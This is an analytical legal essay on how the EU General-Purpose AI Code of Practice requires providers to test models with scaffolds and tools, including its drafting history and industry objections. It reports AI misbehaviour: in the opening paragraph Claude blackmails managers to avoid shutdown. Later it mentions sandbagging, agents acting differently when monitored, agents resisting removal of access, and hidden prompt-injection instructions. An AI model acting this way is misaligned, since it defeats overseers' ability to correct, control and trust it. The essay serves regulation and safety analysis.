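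*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that the provider could draw on when assessing loss of control. Anthropic gave Claude a broad goal and access to a simulated company's emails. Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information it had also found there unless they cancelled the plan. The threat depended on both a propensity to blackmail and an affordance, the email access. Without that access, Claude would not have known about the shutdown or the personal information unless the testers had put them in the prompt.

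Measure 3.2 then requires the provider to run tests that are at least state of the art and assess the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". They must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Because of the words "and/or", Measure 3.2 does not by itself require the provider to test the model with access to a command line. Appendix 3.2 may require this, since tests must match the expected use context under that appendix.

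Under Measure 3.3, the provider models the risk by working out the paths from the model to the harm. It must build on its scenarios and account for what it learned during identification, so it cannot drop the command line from the analysis at this stage. The steps need not run in strict order. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the findings from risk modelling should also inform the design of the tests.

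### Considering and testing

Some invented numbers show what a test adds to the provider's estimate. Suppose 5,000 shops use the assistant and a fifth of them turn on the command line. In tests with the command line, the criminal's message succeeds 3% of the time. If the criminal sends it once to each exposed shop, the expected number of successful attacks is:

5,000 × 0.2 × 0.03 = 30

If the provider had tested the model with the database search alone, the message might have succeeded in only 0.1% of runs. The provider would then expect one successful attack instead of 30, even though it had counted the exposed shops correctly. It can estimate the number of shops and the share with a command line from customer records or market research, but it has to run the model to find the success rate. An average of 30 can also mislead because the shops all use the same model, so one message may work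 in most of the 1,000 exposed shops and another in none.

Considering an affordance and testing it are therefore different duties. The provider must consider relevant affordances when it identifies risks, develops scenarios, models the risks and estimates their probability and severity. It can do much of this without running the model. The duty to test comes from Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 and does not automatically cover every affordance the provider has considered.

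A provider can do no more than consider some entries, because a test of the model cannot by itself measure the offence-defence balance or count future users. For these, the provider has to rely on sources such as market analyses, incident databases and expert interviews, all of which Measure 3.1 gives as examples. A provider can test command-line access, though, and if it chooses not to, it has to guess the success rate.

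If a provider considers an affordance without testing it, its analysis may also have little influence on the decision to release the model. Under Measure 4.1, Signatories must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable measures, but the Measure does not mention affordances by name. The command line can still affect the decision through test results, the risk estimate, or the safety margin, which must allow for uncertainty about risk sources. If the provider does not test with the command line or widen its margin, its capability score will be the same as if it had not considered the extended assistant.

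The provider must also explain in its Model Report its uncertainties and assumptions about how people would use the model and integrate it into systems (Measure 7.3). Measure 10.1 separately requires a detailed description of actual integrations, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". A provider that has never heard of integration C therefore does not have to describe it, but must still disclose its assumptions about integrations in general, and the AI Office can ask why these left out large groups of agents.

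### A wide definition of "model"

The Code's glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and states that one model may have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools". In risk assessment, "model" generally covers all the versions that together make up the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safety measures, and versions in wide use.

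Under this definition, the support assistant with database search and the one with a command line could contain two versions of one model. Under the narrower definition that Sun and colleagues propose, they would be two systems containing the same model. The Commission's published answer on agents, which Gardhouse and colleagues quote, also suggests the second reading, because it treats an agent's interface as part of a system.

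The glossary leaves open whose versions count. A provider could argue that only the versions it supplies itself count, such as a model with built-in web search, and that a customer who adds a tool creates a new system. In support of this argument, the glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions in any conflict, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model does not mention tools. However, the glossary defines "use" of a model to include use by "other actors", and a version can come into wide use because customers connected the tools. Counting these versions too fits the purpose of recital (b) better. The definition still does not require a separate test of every version, because the Code refers to the "relevant" versions "as the context requires".

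### Properties of the model and facts about the world

Appendix 1.3.3 arguably mixes different kinds of risk source. A model's vulnerability to having its guardrails removed is largely a property of the model, but the level of human oversight is a property of the customer's organisation, and the offence-defence balance is a property of the wider world. The heading mentions "other" sources but does not identify which of the thirteen entries are affordances.

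The mixture does little harm when the aim is to find risks. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), an earlier catalogue for general-purpose AI, also has overlapping categories. It offers them as a search aid and lets readers choose their own taxonomy. A provider that finds the same risk under two headings wastes a little time, which is better than missing the risk.

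The mixture causes more trouble where other parts of the Code use the word "affordances" alone. The Model Report must describe a model's affordances, and a material change in them can require an update. If a large customer stops having staff approve refunds, it is unclear whether the model's affordances have changed or only one of the "other" sources. The update rule probably covers that case anyway, because it also applies to material changes in a model's use and integrations. The rule on what the Model Report must describe has no similar provision for entries that belong to neither group, such as a change in the offence-defence balance. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category, and a list with unclear boundaries adds to that uncertainty.

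The list also includes conditions that a provider cannot control or fully predict. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that some risks arise only once a model runs with particular tools in a particular environment, so the provider cannot manage all the risks alone. This is a good reason to limit what a provider must predict about each integration, but a weak reason to remove outside conditions from the list. For example, a provider that cannot improve hospitals' poor computer defences can still respond to them by releasing a model to vetted users first.

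Facts about a model's surroundings can also be easier to establish than facts about the model. Stix and colleagues focus on deployment context, affordances and permissions because researchers have not agreed which capabilities could lead to loss of control, or at what level. For example, a provider can ask its customers whether they have given a model command-line access, even though it may be hard to determine whether the model would misuse that access.

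## When the Code requires testing with scaffolds and tools

Appendix 3.2 of the Code sets minimum conditions for elicitation in every full risk assessment, and those conditions often determine which scaffolds and tools a provider has to test with. They limit a provider's freedom to include command-line access in its scenarios and risk estimate without running the model with a command line.

A provider must complete a full assessment before it places a model on the market, and another when later changes undermine the first. At other times, it must run lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. Measure 1.2 exempts these tests from Appendix 3. A provider may therefore test a model in a plain chat window every week during training, as long as the assessment before release meets Appendix 3.

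### The general duty and the two minimums

In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, Appendix 3.2 begins by requiring signatories to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model during the test. Such deception includes *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Examples of these techniques include changing the computation allowed during the test, the scaffold and the tools, as well as fine-tuning and better prompts.

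The appendix then sets two minimums:

- Under the misuse minimum, the provider must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the risk scenario.
- Under the expected-use minimum, the provider must match the model's "expected use context", for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. Integrations "planned or considered for the model" inform that context. So do integrations "currently used for similar models", if the Signatory knows of them and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model.

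Both minimums follow the words "at least", so a provider that meets them can still breach the general duty. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond the practices that providers already accept as best. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) addresses what that standard requires in practice. Under the glossary's definition, a newly published scaffold could become relevant before any customer adopts it, if it raises scores as much as the scaffold with a reviewer did in Starace's experiment. But the general duty is less specific than the minimums and offers its techniques only as examples, so it will rarely compel the use of a particular scaffold.

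### Matching what misusers can do

To apply the misuse minimum, the provider identifies who would cause the harm in a given scenario, works out how well they could elicit the model's capabilities, and tests the model with elicitation at least that good. The minimum applies even if nobody has built the integration yet, because a capable attacker could build one.

Suppose a criminal gang can spend €50,000 on running a model, and one long attempt at an attack costs €250. The gang can make 200 attempts. If each succeeds with probability 1%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is:

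1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

A provider that made ten attempts would see no success about 90% of the time. Instead of making 200 attempts, it could estimate the success rate of one attempt and calculate the chance of at least one success in 200. But no successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 26% (the one-sided 95% limit), so the result is weak evidence of what the gang could do. The calculation also assumes that the gang can recognise a successful attack, which is usually easy with a break-in.

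The Code does not specify how skilled or well funded the misuse actor is. For protecting models from theft, however, its glossary describes a "non-state external" attacker as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A provider could use that description in its cyber-offence scenario, or it could assume a lone amateur and face a much easier test. Providers write their own scenarios, so they have considerable control over the standard they must meet. The main check is Measure 2.2, which requires the scenarios to be appropriate in number and detail.

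In some scenarios, nobody intends harm. For example, a company's agents might gradually acquire access that no one meant to give them, then resist attempts to remove it. These scenarios have no misuse actor for the testing to match, so only the expected-use minimum and the general duty apply.

### Matching the expected use

"Equivalent" scaffolding does not have to be identical. For integration B, the support assistant, the provider could use a mock order database and refund function, as long as the model can take the same kinds of action as in a real shop. The words "informed by" mean that the integrations shape the context the tests must match, but Appendix 3.2 does not require a separate test for each integration.

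A use context can include the people who use the system as well as its scaffolding and tools. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. After a poor first attempt, Anthropic added newer models and a second agent acting as chief executive, and results in its own offices improved substantially. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Since the software was the same, the likely reason is that the newspaper's staff treated it differently. A provider that reproduced only the scaffold and tools could miss this kind of weakness, so it would also need testers who try to talk the model into bad deals.

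A realistic setting may also reduce the risk of deception. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise. If a model can detect that its tools are fake, the test may not show how it would behave in a shop.

Appendix 3 also requires the provider's tests to have *external validity*, meaning that the results represent behaviour outside the test. The glossary suggests showing this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. Test teams must also have enough engineering support to find software faults that artificially lower scores, such as the grading error that Liu found in an agent leaderboard.

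### A decision procedure

For one risk scenario and one integration, a provider can apply the two minimums by answering five questions:

1. Could a misuse actor in this scenario elicit the model as well as this integration does? If so, the provider's elicitation must be at least as strong.
2. Has anyone whose plans count planned or considered the integration for this model? If so, it forms part of the expected use context.
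3. If not, do people currently use the integration with a similar model?
4. If they do, does the provider know about it?
5. If it knows, can it exclude a similar use of its own model? If it cannot, the integration forms part of the expected use context.

Writing *M* for a yes to question 1, *P* for question 2, *S* for question 3, *K* for question 4 and *X* for question 5, the tests must take account of the integration if

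*M* or *P* or (*S* and *K* and not *X*)

If this condition is not met, the provider still has to check whether the general duty requires more. The table applies the procedure to a cyber-offence scenario.

| Integration | Misuse minimum | Expected-use minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A, the provider's own coding agent | Applies if attackers can get access to it or build something as good | Applies, because the provider planned it |
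| B, already running on the provider's previous model | Requires the provider to match an attacker's skill at writing hidden instructions | Applies, because the provider knows of it and expects the customer to upgrade |
| C, unknown to the provider | Applies if attackers could use it or build something as good | Does not apply |
| C, after the provider learns of it | As before | Applies if people use it with a similar model and the provider cannot exclude a similar use |

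For B, the expected-use minimum means testing the assistant with the database and the refund tool, and the misuse minimum adds a criminal who hides instructions in a customer's message. Testing the assistant only with honest customers would satisfy only the expected-use minimum.

C is the framework that runs fifty copies of a model together. Suppose people already use it with a rival's model of similar ability, but the provider has never heard of it. The expected-use minimum doesn't cover C, because the provider doesn't know about it. The misuse minimum applies regardless of what the provider knows, so if the gang could download C, the provider's testing must match what the gang could achieve with it. The provider can do this without using C itself, but a single agent in a simple loop may be too weak.

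Suppose a researcher tells the provider about C fifteen business days before the planned release. The provider sells access to anyone and cannot rule out a similar use. Large groups of agents then become part of the expected use context in every scenario where they make a difference, including loss-of-control scenarios, which may have no misuse actor.

Fifteen days may not be enough time to respond. Appendix 3.4 gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, including design, debugging, running and analysis. Adapting an existing test may take less time, or the provider may be able to show that an earlier test was equivalent. Otherwise it should postpone the release. Measure 7.7 lets a Signatory acting in good faith deliver its full Model Report up to 15 business days late, but the Signatory must still complete the assessment before release. If the provider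 learned of C only after release, Measure 7.6 would determine whether it had to update its report.

### Whose plans count

Legal commentators treat wording of this kind as unsettled. The first scholarly commentary devoted to the Act's general-purpose model rules, published in April 2026, sets out the strongest arguments for competing readings. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, says that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation" (Institute for Law & AI, *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026). Gardhouse and colleagues read Appendix 3.2, together with Measure 3.2, as requiring providers to elicit a model's capabilities in practice, including when the model is part of a system with tools or scaffolding. This reading rules out testing only in a chat window but leaves open which systems count.

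Appendix 3.2 does not specify who must have "planned or considered" an integration. A narrow reading counts only the provider's own plans, which would cover A but not a new product that a customer is preparing, while a broad reading counts anyone's plans. Elsewhere, the Code names Signatories when a provision is limited to them: Measure 3.5 refers to systems that "Signatories themselves" provide, and Measure 7.1 to how "Signatories intend the model to operate".

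However, the broad reading would oddly make the provider responsible for a stranger's secret plan but not for an existing integration of a similar model that it had never heard of, because the knowledge condition applies only to integrations of similar models. A middle reading avoids this by including other people's plans once the provider knows of them. For example, if the software firm behind B has early access to the new model and tells the provider that it is building an assistant, the provider should test for that assistant even if no earlier version exists. In Recital (e), Signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with downstream providers in risk assessment, which gives this reading some support.

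"Considered" covers more than "planned". If a product team designs a web-browsing agent and then drops the idea, the provider has still considered it. Whether it remains part of the *expected* use should depend on why the team dropped it. A customer with lower costs may build an agent that looked unprofitable to the provider, but customers probably will not build one if the model's interface cannot support browsing.

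The word also gives providers a reason to think less about possible uses, because they will then have considered fewer integrations. Measure 7.1 partly corrects this by requiring the Model Report to describe how the provider expects people to use the model. A provider that publishes software for building agents will also find it hard to argue that it never considered agents.

The appendix joins planned integrations and integrations of similar models with "and/or". It is more plausible that this wording accounts for models with only one kind of integration than that it lets a provider choose one group and ignore the other. The second reading would let a provider test its own polished product and disregard thousands of known customer systems, which is hard to reconcile with the Code's instruction to interpret every Measure in light of its purpose.

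### Similar models and known uses

The condition about similar models could have no effect on the most advanced releases, which have the greatest potential for new risks. The glossary defines a similar model as one that the Signatory can assume has materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. A provider could argue that no similar model exists because its new model is more capable than any other.

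The rest of the definition weakens this argument because it lists "safe reference models" among similar models. These can include any earlier model for which the provider completed a full assessment and found the risks acceptable. Under the glossary, "including" introduces a minimum set. If the previous generation automatically counts as similar, what customers built on it is relevant to the new model. A provider could reply that even a reference model counts only if its capabilities are close enough, but then expressly including reference models would add little to the definition.

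The reference to affordances causes another difficulty. C lets the rival's model work in groups of fifty, which the new model cannot yet do. If this difference made the two models dissimilar, an integration could be disqualified for adding something new. The comparison makes more sense if it covers only the affordances the models have before the integration is added.

"Known to the Signatory" most naturally means actual knowledge, since the Code uses the wider standard "reasonably foresee" elsewhere. But Measure 3.1 separately requires the provider to gather *model-independent information*, which is relevant to a risk but not tied to one model. Suggested methods include web searches, literature reviews and market analyses. Measure 3.2 requires the findings to inform the design of the tests.

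Measure 3.1 does not presume that a provider knows everything on the internet. Its methods are only suggestions, the breadth of the search must be appropriate to the risk, and its example of a market analysis concerns the capabilities of other models, not their integrations. A reasonable search would not find C if it were a bank's private software, but an appropriate search for a cyber-offence or loss-of-control scenario should find it if it were among the most downloaded agent frameworks. A provider that avoided looking might fall outside the literal wording of the expected-use minimum, but would probably breach Measure 3.1.

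The Signatory is the whole company, not just its evaluation team. If a support engineer at the provider spends a week helping C's developer fix a connection problem, the provider could hardly claim that C was unknown to it, even if the evaluation team never heard about the work. To apply the condition properly, a provider needs a way for sales and support staff to tell the evaluation team what they learn about customers' systems.

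### Excluding a use

Read literally, a provider "cannot exclude" a use if there is any chance of it. For a model on open sale, this would include every known integration of a similar model, however rare. On a more moderate reading, a provider can exclude a similar use if it has good grounds to believe that the use will not happen. The phrase "expected use context" supports the moderate reading, as does the glossary's definition of elicitation, which refers to what a model can "likely" attain. Recital (g) favours the literal reading, because it gives the precautionary principle an important role where scientific evidence is incomplete.

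Forbidding a use is unlikely to be enough on either reading. Gardhouse and colleagues report a comparable position in the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which concern other parts of the Act. Under that draft, a disclaimer in the terms of service does not keep a general-purpose AI system out of the high-risk category if the system's accompanying materials show that a high-risk use is feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

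The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) quotes more lenient Commission wording, again about other duties, under which "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use should not alone trigger" the obligations. But the firm finds it unclear how a provider could show that a use was unauthorised, other than by pointing to its usage terms. Neither text governs Appendix 3.2, and the first is only a draft, but they suggest that a provider should not rely on a contractual ban alone.

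Technical limits are better evidence, but a provider must check that they work. If it caps each account at ten simultaneous sessions, a user with five accounts can still run fifty copies. The cap excludes C only if the provider also controls who can open accounts and can detect people who cooperate. Blocking C by name would not be enough either, because Appendix 3.2 refers to a "similar use", and another framework could do the same thing. A provider may be able to exclude many uses if it supplies a few vetted customers, but almost none if it publishes its model's parameters for download.

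A provider that cannot control C may still be the party best placed to test it. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann) divides duties along the value chain according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. For C, these principles do not all assign the duty to the same party. The developer controls the framework's design, but the provider is paid for the use of all fifty copies and probably has far more computing power and evaluation expertise. This is a stronger reason to make the provider test C once it knows of it than to make it search for every obscure framework.

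### What the provider must write down

The Code's documentation duties apply even to integrations that neither minimum covers. For example, Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to explain assumptions about integration. These assumptions are more useful to the AI Office when they are specific. The AI Office could check a statement such as "We assumed that no customer would run more than ten cooperating copies, because our largest existing customer runs six", but could do little with "We considered a range of deployments".

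The same assumption should appear under Measure 7.2, which requires the provider to list reasonably foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting the risk. If the safety case depends on groups staying below ten, the arrival of C is one of those conditions. Once the provider knows how C works, its records under Measure 10.1 must cover C. The provider must keep these records for at least ten years after releasing the model and give them to the AI Office on request.

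The Model Report must also describe how the provider elicited the model in each relevant evaluation, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. These samples should make it fairly easy to see whether the model had tools, because a real agent test would normally include tool requests, results and further requests, not only the questions and answers found in a chat window test.

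### The safety margin

Even a good test may understate what a model can do, so Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin when the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible under-elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and capability improvements after the assessment. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

In the earlier worked case, the provider needed stronger safeguards if its model could complete 30% of a set of tasks, and the model completed 20% in a plain loop. Treating the margin as percentage points, the provider can accept the risk without those safeguards only if

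measured score + margin < threshold

The model passes with a margin of 5 points, which brings the total to 25%, but fails with a margin of 15 points, which brings it to 35%. Suppose outsiders later found better scaffolds that raised the scores of the provider's last three models by 4, 9 and 15 points. A 5-point margin would have been too small for two of the three, and the provider would find it hard to justify reusing it.

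A provider with a wide margin must still test any integration that either minimum covers, because the margin is an additional requirement. The margin is more useful for integrations that do not exist yet or that the provider does not know about. But the provider needs evidence to set its size, and there is little evidence for fifty cooperating agents.

### Relief for similarly safe models

Appendix 2 reduces the burden for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a *safe reference model*. A model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or if a full assessment found its risks acceptable. The provider must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

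The new model must then meet three conditions. The provider must not reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario. The model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Finally, the provider must know of no differences in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased. The provider applies these conditions to each systemic risk separately, so a model might meet them for biological weapons but not for cyber offence.

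If the model qualifies, the provider does not have to arrange independent external evaluations or give outside evaluators free access after release for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates of the Model Report. Appendix 2 contains no express exemption from Appendix 3.2, so the provider's own tests must still meet both minimums, but the provider does not have to have an outside evaluator check that they do.

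That check would have been useful, because the comparison between the models can miss the effects of scaffolds and tools in three ways:

- A reference model released before July 2025 may never have had a test that met Appendix 3.2. A new model could then be "similarly safe" to one whose risks as an agent nobody has assessed to that standard.
- The list of differences leaves out affordances. A provider could release a model with the same abilities as the reference but with a new command line attached. The command line should still count if it creates a materially different scenario or gives other reasonable grounds for concern, but the provider has to notice this itself.
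- The result can depend on the scaffold in which the benchmarks run. In the CORE-Bench results, GPT-5.4 was far behind Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent, but ahead by one task when each model ran in its own maker's coding scaffold.

A report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre finds that evaluating systemic risk requires more than traditional capability assessments. It proposes combining them with safety benchmarks, which are still in development. If a reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

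### Interpretation and enforcement by the AI Office

The AI Office could settle many of these uncertainties by issuing guidance on the Act, because recital (i) requires Signatories to interpret the chapter in accordance with that guidance. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting asked for such guidance on the day the Commission published the final text. In their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they also recommended regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years.

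Until guidance settles a point, providers make the first decision. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the Code leaves providers to choose measures they consider "appropriate" or "state of the art" and to justify the choice. They think this flexibility may help the rules adapt but also invites different interpretations and makes enforcement harder. If two providers both knew about C, one might test it while the other relied on a session cap. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the cap excluded a similar use.

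Providers that have not signed the Code may face similar questions. In *From Code to Compliance*, Soder and Prović (2025) think the Code indicates how the Commission will probably interpret the Act, and expect that other ways of showing compliance may attract closer scrutiny. They also question whether the AI Office can build enough technical expertise to use its powers. The drafters, who shared that concern, supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and warned in July 2025 that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI. Without someone in that role, the AI Office might not learn of a framework like C before the provider does.

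## How the duty changed between drafts, and the dispute over its breadth

The conditions in Appendix 3.2 came out of eight months of public drafting. Thirteen independent experts, appointed by the AI Office as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The Commission published the final text in July 2025. During that time the drafters gave up an attempt to make some customers test the systems they built, and twice changed the wording that determines which integrations a provider must consider. Microsoft objected to the December and March drafts, arguing that a model provider's duties should stop at the model.

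### Testing by licensees in the second draft

The November draft was 36 pages long, and its drafters called it light in detail. They used it partly to put open questions to commenters, who sent 354 submissions. The 66-page *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, December 2024) is a better starting point for a comparison. According to its notes, most changes to the rules on collecting evidence answered requests to define terms such as "scientific rigour". The drafters also adapted those rules to different ways of releasing a model, such as open source, and moved post-release monitoring into the same group of rules.

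Measure 10.5 of the second draft, "Models as part of systems", treated providers differently depending on whether they built systems themselves. A provider that planned to do so had to account for that use where it was relevant to the risk, for example by testing with the same kind of scaffold or tools. If the deployment environment later changed in a major way, the provider had to re-evaluate the model, at least in part.

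A provider that built no systems, and only licensed its model to businesses or published it as open source, had to enforce licence terms requiring each licensee (a company using the model under the licence) to test the model. The test had to use a system representative of the one the licensee planned to use, and be as rigorous as the provider's own, with some allowance for the licensee's resources. The provider could supply tools and scientific information for the test but did not have to.

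The licensing clause would not have applied in the running example, because the provider there builds a system itself. The provider would have had to test that system, its coding agent (integration A), but the clause would not have required it to test the software firm's support assistant (integration B). The Measure did begin with a general requirement that evaluations be able to assess the model "when integrated into an AI system", but a provider could argue that testing A was enough to meet it. The clause would not have applied to most of the largest providers either, because they sell their own products.

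The clause would have been very hard to enforce for open-source models. A provider that publishes its model for download may not know who its licensees are, and a licence that required every licensee to run a rigorous test would arguably no longer be open source in the usual sense. The developer of integration C, the framework that runs fifty copies of a model, might not be a licensee, because the framework contains no model. The duty would then have fallen on each person who downloaded C and connected it to a model.

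Measure 10.12, on monitoring, was broader. It required every provider to gather information about how people integrated and used the model, at least for risks in the highest tier. The provider had to use and enforce licence agreements that obliged licensees to share "key evidence about systemic risks", especially where other methods gave too little information. The measure would have covered B whether or not the provider also sold a coding agent. A proposed indicator set a target for half of all licensees to report actionable evidence for the highest tiers. A provider with 2,000 licensees would need reports from 1,000 of them to meet that target, even if only a few had noticed anything worth reporting.

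Two other Measures contributed to the final wording. Measure 10.4, on elicitation, required the provider to match the realistic abilities of misusers and to use the best-known combination of techniques for its model or comparable ones. That included techniques outsiders had documented in enough detail to reproduce, so a published scaffold could raise the standard even if the provider had never used it. Measure 10.6 required tests to match the "expected usage context", but its examples were languages and types of media, such as images, while scaffolds and tools came under Measure 10.5.

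### The third draft and the final text

Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published after 336 submissions on the second draft, had the broadest wording of the three versions. Measure II.4.7 required evaluations to take into account "reasonably foreseeable integrations of the model into an AI system", as necessary and appropriate to the risk. This included systems that other companies built. Because a reasonable-foreseeability standard includes what a careful provider should anticipate, the measure could cover a system even if the provider had never heard of it.

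The third draft replaced the licensing duties with a requirement that providers use best efforts to cooperate with licensees and downstream providers. The drafters' note describes the main change as an end to mandatory "information collection through licensing", which understates it, because Measure 10.5 had also required licensees to run tests. For testing, the new requirement applied only to a provider that put its model on the market, built no systems itself, and lacked enough information about other people's systems to assess the risks effectively. A similar clause on monitoring applied more widely, but neither clause could compel a customer to respond.

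The drafters also removed the numerical indicators, because they thought providers could meet many of them without achieving their purpose. The second draft had encouraged providers to test less where they already knew how similar models behaved, but models counted as similar only if their scaffolding and deployment context also matched closely. In the third draft, the drafters limited most of this relief to models derived directly from a safe one, and noted that a broad definition of "similar models" could open "a big loop-hole". Under the final Appendix 3.2, similarity can also add to the provider's work, because known integrations of a similar model become part of the expected use context.

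That appendix combines material from three Measures of the earlier drafts. The duty to match misusers comes from the Measure on elicitation. The phrase "expected use context" comes from the Measure on languages and media, but the final text applies it to scaffolds and tools, which previously had their own Measure. The final text no longer uses "reasonably foreseeable" to describe which integrations the tests must cover, although recital (b) still uses it for the assessment as a whole.

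| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing inside systems | The provider's own planned systems, where relevant to the risk | Reasonably foreseeable integrations, including other companies' | Integrations planned or considered, and known integrations of similar models unless the provider can exclude a similar use |
| Duties passed to licensees | Test a representative system, if the provider builds none itself | No duty to test | No duty to test |
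| Information from integrators | Licence terms that require licensees to share evidence of risk | Best efforts to cooperate where the provider lacks information | A recital on cooperation, and records of the integrations the provider is aware of |

One reading of this history is that the provider took back responsibility for testing and, in return, had to consider only integrations it knew about. This reading fits a provider that only sells licences. In December, its customers would have tested their own systems, but by July the provider had to do the testing itself.

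It fits a provider with its own products less well, because its customers never had a duty to test. Under Measure 10.5, such a provider could have concentrated on A. Under the third draft, it had to consider B as well, and also C if a careful provider would have foreseen it. Under the final Code, it must consider B, and also C once it knows that people use C with a similar model. For most large providers, the final duty is therefore narrower than the March proposal but broader than the December one.

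The limit to known integrations is also partial, because in all three versions the duty to match capable misusers applies whether or not the provider knows about the scaffold those misusers would use.

### Objections from industry and civil society

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025) and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), both in the German parliament's lobby register, argue for a narrow duty. The register entry that lists them, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), names Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, Microsoft's German subsidiary, as the filer. The entry's declared aims include a sensible division of responsibilities between the makers of foundation models, the providers of AI systems and the users of those systems.

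Microsoft sent the papers to the German economy ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025, both times after the drafters' deadline for comments. The ministry was still worth persuading because member states sit on the AI Board, which later had to assess whether the Code was adequate.

The February paper argues that several commitments go beyond the AI Act by "implicating AI systems", and that the Code should cover only what a provider can do "exclusively at the model layer". Microsoft asked the drafters to remove provisions that would have a provider evaluate its model for "all existing and future system-level deployment scenarios" relevant to a risk.

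Measure 10.5 of the second draft was narrower than Microsoft's reading. It covered the provider's own planned systems and, for providers that built none, one representative system per licensee. Microsoft's reading has some basis in the Measure's opening sentence, which set no limit. Microsoft also puts models into many products, so its own planned systems alone could be a long list.

Microsoft also objected to committing providers to "a specific percentage of engineering hours". For the most severe risks, the second draft proposed that elicitation should take 75% as many hours as the provider's largest project outside safety, so a 40,000-hour project would imply 30,000 hours of elicitation. But this figure was one of the "potential" indicators, which the drafters called preliminary, and the commitment itself was to match the effort "roughly". The drafters removed the figure in the third draft.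 They thought it was unsuitable for the size and structure of many providers, and insufficient in any case.

In the April paper, Microsoft argued that the Code should not oblige providers to "conduct, mandate, or report on" system-level evaluations. The third draft would have required providers to conduct tests that took foreseeable integrations into account, and to report in the Model Report how they had done so. It would not have required them to mandate tests by anyone else, because the drafters had already dropped that duty.

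Microsoft's proposed amendment also named the wrong provision. To remove the system-level requirement, Microsoft asked for the deletion of Measure II.11.1, which covered independent external assessors, instead of Measure II.4.7, which covered systems. This was probably a slip, since Microsoft describes II.11.1 correctly elsewhere in the same paper and asks only to make external assessment optional. Deleting II.11.1 would have removed the duty to bring in external assessors and left the duty to consider integrations intact.

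Other industry groups complained more generally. In an open letter reported in Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, twelve associations called the third draft "encouraging" but "still insufficient", and said its reporting obligations were still too cumbersome. In July the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, welcomed the final text's "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act", according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Microsoft signed the Code, but Meta refused to.

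Smaller companies that build on other people's models had different interests. The appliedAI Institute for Europe, a non-profit that aims to make compliance cheaper and faster for start-ups, smaller firms and public institutions, welcomed the third draft in *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers*. Under the second draft, some of these organisations could have had to pay for tests that their model provider would otherwise have run.

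Civil society groups criticised the drafts as too weak, but mainly on other points. In its Lobbyregister entry, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle* (2024), the Future of Life Institute asked for mandatory testing by qualified, independent third parties. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) warned that, on transparency and fundamental rights, the third draft moved further from the spirit of the Act.

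Independent testing is indirectly relevant to integrations because an outside evaluator can question a provider's choice of scaffolds. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows that model providers had dedicated workshops during the drafting. The chairs planned to invite civil society and downstream companies to more workshops.

### Whether the Act reaches systems

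The objections about scope and duplication are legal. On scope, Microsoft can rely on point (a) of Article 55(1), which concerns evaluating the model, while its opponents can rely on point (b), which concerns risks from the model's use. The drafters also gave a technical reason for looking beyond the model, writing in a recital of the third draft that a system's architecture, its other software and the computing power available to it matter to "the model's capabilities and safeguards".

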